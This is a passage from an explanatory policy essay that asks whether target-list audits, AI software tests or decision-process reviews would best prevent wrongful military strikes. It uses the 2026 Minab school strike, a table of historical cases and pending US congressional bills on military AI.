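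Lists of fixed sites are also easier to inspect than models, because an auditor doesn't have to understand how any software works. Corrections to a list remain useful when the software changes. The Pentagon turned from Anthropic's Claude to other suppliers in 2026, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was part of Maven during the Iran war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Testers would have learned little about Grok from testing Claude, but a corrected label on a school would be useful with either model.

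*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) relays new testimony about how badly the records were kept, given by a former DIA target analyst in a Sky documentary. He said that analysts routinely warned senior staff that records had gone years without review, although an internal rule required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He also said that Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, that staff had completed the full file for very few of them, and that managers considered the level of upkeep acceptable. This is one man's account, but it fits the other reports about the database.

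Upkeep on that scale is feasible. If Iran has 300,000 potential targets and a proper check takes two hours, a five-year cycle needs 60,000 checks a year, or 120,000 hours, which is work for about 70 full-time analysts. If staff developed only a tenth of the sites and left the rest off every target list, seven analysts could do it. But a schedule alone would not have been enough to correct the Minab record. A three-to-five-year cycle would have brought it up for review two or three times between 2016 and 2026, and staff reportedly did review the building several times without fixing the record.

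According to heise online's summary, Baker blames the combination of outdated data and a highly accelerated, software-supported targeting process. His position is therefore less one-sided than the phrase "lists first" suggests.

### The case for starting with the software

People who worry more about the software object that people no longer finish a target list before the machine starts work. Commanders can have Maven generate and rank a list within minutes. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Other accounts don't go that far, and Klare's own article calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Even if he is right, an audit of the database could have caught the error at any time in the ten years before the war, while an audit of the target list would have been possible only in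 the short time between its creation and the attack.

Errors inside a model are also harder to see. Anyone can read the label "naval missile storage" and compare it with a picture, but a learned score has no text to check. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that the military struggles to inspect suppliers' proprietary targeting algorithms for hidden biases that lead to civilians being misidentified. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that statistical inference can replace the qualitative judgments that the law of war requires and gradually lower the standard of civilian protection.

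The military may not know where to look for such errors. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without that information, nobody can compare the error rates of AI-assisted strikes and other strikes.

Speed is the most important part of the argument. Woodcock and Dorsey write that delays in targeting, which commanders tend to see as inefficiency, give people time to verify, doubt and assess the law. They cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the war, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Twenty reviewers working round the clock would have had 23 minutes for each of the 5,000 targets, but would have only 72 seconds for each at 1,000 an hour.

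Woodcock and Dorsey also write that Grok generated 2,000 of those targets, which probably overstates its role. The number matches a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, who, according to Just Security, said that Grok "contributed to workflows" in Maven behind strikes on 2,000 targets. That could mean that Grok proposed the targets or that it summarised documents about them.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also sees a loss in moving away from conventional planning, in which many people with different expertise check one another as they work. An AI system may take the same factors into account, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its decision.

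The Minab case shows a weakness in this position. Nobody has shown that software produced the wrong label, and Woodcock and Dorsey think asking whether AI mistook the school for a base is too narrow. They object that software moved old intelligence into operations faster than people could question it. A laboratory test of the model would not reveal this problem, because the harm depends on how many people review the output and how long they have.

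### The case for starting with the decision process

Crootof argues that whether AI was involved is the wrong question. In her view, the Pentagon used, and probably still uses, a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection". She compares the Minab school strike with the strikes in Kunduz and Kabul, where officials also spoke of a tragic accident or mistake but no AI system was to blame. She accepts that bad data probably led to the Minab strike and that AI can magnify old errors and create new ones, and she sees these as reasons to design the whole process with care.

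She also points out that the United States had started to do this. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for reducing civilian harm, partly by using AI tools. It then issued a formal policy and hired about 166 people across the department. She writes that the policies and positions were eliminated under Defense Secretary Hegseth. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal warning that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

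Crootof does not expect companies to make up for this. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Most contractors have little reason to take such a stand, because the law shields them from liability for defects and they want future contracts.

Her solution is to change incentives. She argues that international criminal law rightly sets a high bar, but that this leaves accidents without any remedy, and that victims can't count on compensation even when a court convicts somebody. She has long proposed mechanisms to compensate harmed civilians and hold institutions accountable for accidents. A command that had to pay for each wrong strike would have a financial reason to keep its records current, so her proposal could achieve part of what Baker wants.

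CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings came out three months after her article and strengthens her argument. But focusing on process has a practical disadvantage, because the leaders who would have to repair the process are the ones who cut it. An outside inspector with a legal right to sample a database could do so without their support.

### One sum behind the three positions

For strikes on recorded sites, the disagreement concerns different parts of a single calculation:

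wrong strikes = strikes × share of records that are wrong × share of wrong records that reviewers miss

Correcting the list lowers the share of records that are wrong, and a better review process lowers the share of those errors that reviewers miss. Faster software can raise the number of strikes and, by leaving reviewers less time, the share of errors they miss.

In the earlier example, 25 of the 1,000 listed sites were now civilian, and striking the whole list in one day instead of ten raised the number of civilian sites hit from 2 or 3 to 17 or 18. To bring that number back down without slowing the strikes, analysts would have to reduce the wrong records from 25 to 3 or 4. At the invented rate of change used earlier, checking every site once a year would do that.

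Good records and careful review can therefore each make up for the lack of the other. A force is most at risk of error when it neglects both, as anonymous accounts of Minab describe. However, this calculation relies on a guess about the share of errors that a hurried review misses, and it covers only errors that begin with a record. When software writes the entries, as Lavender did, the share of wrong records depends on the model, so checking the list and testing the software become the same task.

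### The cases side by side

The table applies the three approaches to the failures described so far. "Yes" means a competent check beforehand would probably have exposed the fault. These judgments were made with hindsight.

| Case | Check of the list or stored data | Test of the software | Review of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | No: no stored record was at fault | Perhaps: a trial of the display with its crew | Perhaps: drills in checking labels against raw data |
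| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | Yes: the embassy's address was old | No: people did the matching | Yes: the CIA had no written procedure |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Yes: the stored missile profile was too broad | Yes: a trial with friendly jets coming in to land | Perhaps: the crew lacked equipment and had learned to trust the system |
| Rahinah Ibrahim, no-fly list, 2005 | Yes: the agent had not meant to list her | No | Perhaps: a second reader with her file |
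| Journalists and van, Baghdad, 2007 | No | No | Perhaps: by one soldier's account, the rules were very loose |
| Sergio Ramirez, credit check, 2011 | No: the list was right | Yes: a trial on common names | Yes: the company had just lost a similar case |
| Hospital, Kunduz, 2015 | No: the entry was right | No | Yes: the crew flew without the list |
| Buildings in Tabqa, 2017 | Yes: one old report lay behind each headquarters | No | Yes: a file warned that the evidence was insufficient |
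| Farm workers' vehicle, Syria, 2019 | No: the vehicle was on no list | Perhaps: software picked it out | Perhaps: a second look at who was inside |
| Hospitals on the UN's Syria list, 2019 | No, except where coordinates were wrong | No | Perhaps: it is unclear who received the coordinates |
| Family car, Kabul, 2021 | No | No | Perhaps: somebody assigned to argue against the theory |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Yes: a sample found one name in ten wrong | Yes: the same sample | Yes: reviewers took 20 seconds a name |
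| Shaun Thompson, London, 2024 | No: police had listed his brother | Perhaps: a test gives only the rate of false matches | Perhaps: officers doubted the match and carried on |
| Aid convoy, Gaza, 2024 | No: the plan named the vehicles | No | Yes: the brigade did not know the plan |
| Boat strikes, from 2025 | No | No | No: the dispute is about the policy |
| School, Minab, 2026 | Yes: the label was out of date | Perhaps: only with real records of old sites | Yes: commanders reportedly bypassed warnings |

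A process review gets a clear yes in seven of the 16 cases, a check of stored data in six, and a software test in three. Software testing scores low mostly because of which cases were chosen. Software classified, matched or proposed something in only seven of them, and a software test gets a yes or a perhaps in all seven. The share of such cases will grow as more targeting runs through software.

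The high score for process reviews is also a little too high, because investigators can describe almost any mistake as a fault in procedure once they know what happened. Before the Kunduz strike, a reviewer would have had to notice, among hundreds of other things, that a crew might take off before anyone had loaded the no-strike list. Someone checking records has the narrower job of finding out whether a particular building matches its description in the file.

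Crootof treats the *Vincennes* case as automation bias because the ship's system displayed the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the system was right and the crew overrode it. Either way, the crew had data that contradicted their decision, so a trial of sailors using the display under pressure would have been more informative than a test of the software alone.

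In several cases someone had noticed the fault, but the attack went ahead. An officer doubted the Belgrade target, the Tabqa file contained a warning, Israeli staff measured Lavender's errors, and an analyst recognised the Minab school in 2019. More checking of either the lists or the models would have helped only if the findings could stop a strike.

### What the existing rules cover

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops and fields them.

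The directive also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, but this does not make it cover the target records. S. 4697, a Senate bill published on GovInfo, gives the usual definition of such a weapon as one that engages only targets a human operator has already selected. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates that officers have entered fits this definition. Because the definition takes the human's selection as its starting point, it does not address mistakes in that selection, such as the one in Minab.

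Legal reviews of new weapons also come too early to catch outdated entries in a target list. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Lawyers normally do these reviews before a force adopts the weapon, so they can assess whether a missile is accurate enough, but not whether a particular building is still a naval base. They also disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as a "means or method".

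Tests of models have a similar limit. Testers can measure how often software recognises a tank in a picture, and they can repeat the test in snow. But Wood and colleagues point out that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and limits of its use usually matter far more. For Maven, that context includes the database. Software that displays every record exactly as stored would pass a test of its display even if some of the records were wrong.

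Purchasing rules could fill the gap, since the Pentagon can write conditions into what it buys. Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They followed an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage and asked at each step whether the rules gave staff usable instructions. The route worked for frequent deliveries and general cybersecurity. But the controls on human oversight and the origin of data were scattered across supplementary documents, outside the documents and decisions staff use to run a programme, so each office has to work out for itself how to apply them.

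Guidance on human oversight exists, but a programme office can complete its paperwork without using it. The study also found weak or missing direction on training data. Even a perfect rule on training data would not have covered the Minab record, because "data" here means the examples a model learns from and the material staff test it on. It does not include a target database, which the software searches after the Pentagon has bought that software.

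The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for auditable data sources but set no age limit and no tolerable error rate. The rules for target records are in the Joint Chiefs' targeting instruction, which sets a maximum age for intelligence and requires revalidation. These rules bind the staff who keep the lists, whatever software they use. None of the AI rules described here requires software to display the age of the evidence or to hold back a record that has passed its age limit. Some civilian law goes further, such as the EU's requirement to review each entry on its new travel watch list every year.

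### What Congress has proposed

In May and June 2026 senators introduced half a dozen bills on military AI, hoping to influence the annual defence bill for 2027. Just Security compared them and found wide agreement on human control, training, testing, monitoring and bans on the riskiest uses. It also found that the bills don't specify how much time or information a person needs for a review to count. If operators approve only a system's final output and never examine the underlying data, Just Security doubts that they exercise meaningful control.

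The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would reach Maven most directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including those for developing targets. Clark called this a "big change". The directive would then cover decision-support systems as well as weapons, but its rules would still be about systems, and whether they also covered the records would depend on how the Pentagon wrote them.

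The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. The Arms Control Association describes a framework that would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". According to the text on GovInfo, the purpose of such records in another Senate bill, S. 4682, is to let reviewers check after an attack whether it complied with the rules. Such records could have settled much of the argument over Minab and ended the military's uncertainty about which strikes used AI, but the school would still have been on the target list.

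The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It might omit stale records, because software that passes on a wrong label unaltered has not failed in the usual sense. Near misses would be the most useful entries for target data. If reviewers removed 40 targets in a week because the buildings had changed use, a log of those removals would reveal the database's deterioration before anyone died.

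Several proposals concern testing:

- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators.
- Senator Adam Schiff's would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present.
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review.

Slotkin's standard would work well for recognising tanks, but to test software on target records, testers need to know the right answer. If they take it from the official database, they will mark software wrong for reporting a school in Minab and right for repeating "military". They would have to establish independently what stands at each site, which amounts to auditing the list. Gillibrand's rule could have helped if somebody had programmed the software to treat a conflict with public maps as an anomaly. Just Security's own suggestion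 is the most relevant to Minab. It is to test whether systems that help develop targets can identify civilians and protected buildings and alert operators to the risk.

These proposals also need institutions to carry them out. The Senate text gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the department has cut by two-thirds this year. The bill has also moved slowly. A vote to take it up in the Senate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed a version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. A week later, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to add robust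 limits.

Political attention may be shifting towards data. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior senators demanded investigations in September and warned that unreliable data and AI-generated falsehoods could lead to lethal mistakes. But the provisions described here still set no maximum age for the evidence behind a target, require no random sampling of the database, and would not oblige the Pentagon to tell Congress what share of its records is wrong. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, who says Congress is responding to concern about autonomous systems that kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker. That concern does not describe Minab, where somebody approved the target.

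### Can an accurate list serve a bad policy?

All of this assumes that a government may lawfully attack the people on the list if its records are correct. Critics of list audits reply that the worst decisions are often about who belongs on the list. In the example of ten bombed houses in Gaza, a perfect list would have spared 11 people and left 90 civilians dead. An auditor of the boat strikes could confirm that every crew had a connection to a listed group and still learn nothing about whether the killings were lawful. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* describes a court brief in which human rights and technology groups called mass killing with the help of AI a war crime.

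An audit could even make such a policy easier to carry out. The clearest example is the Israeli army's sample check of Lavender, after which officers could stop examining the evidence behind each name. A published figure of 99% for an American database might similarly reassure members of Congress, and some might then ask fewer questions about why the force was striking 340 targets a day.

This objection is sound, but it applies equally to the alternatives. A model can pass every test and find exactly the people a reckless order describes, and staff can follow every step of a careful process and still reach an unlawful result. In the table, none of the three approaches gets a yes for the boat strikes. A court, a legislature or someone else outside the targeting system has to judge the inclusion criteria. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon official, doubts that anyone is doing so and told ProPublica,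 "There's zero accountability."

Auditing a list can help those outsiders, because an auditor needs a written rule for what belongs on the list to decide whether an entry is correct. For the boats, the military would have to define a "connection". For Lavender, the Israeli military would have had to say whether a civil defence worker counts as a member of Hamas. An auditor could also report the make-up of the list, such as how many people on it are commanders and how many are cooks or drivers, which would be more useful to a court than an accuracy rate.

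An audit would also make it harder for commanders to claim they didn't know about errors in their records. Woodcock and Dorsey write that relying on intelligence known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than an accident, and that the legal test is what a commander knew or should have known. An officer who has received a report that 15 records in every 1,000 are wrong can't easily call the next mistaken strike unforeseeable. That gives commands a reason to correct their records but also a reason not to commission the audit, so the duty to audit would have to come from outside the chain of command.
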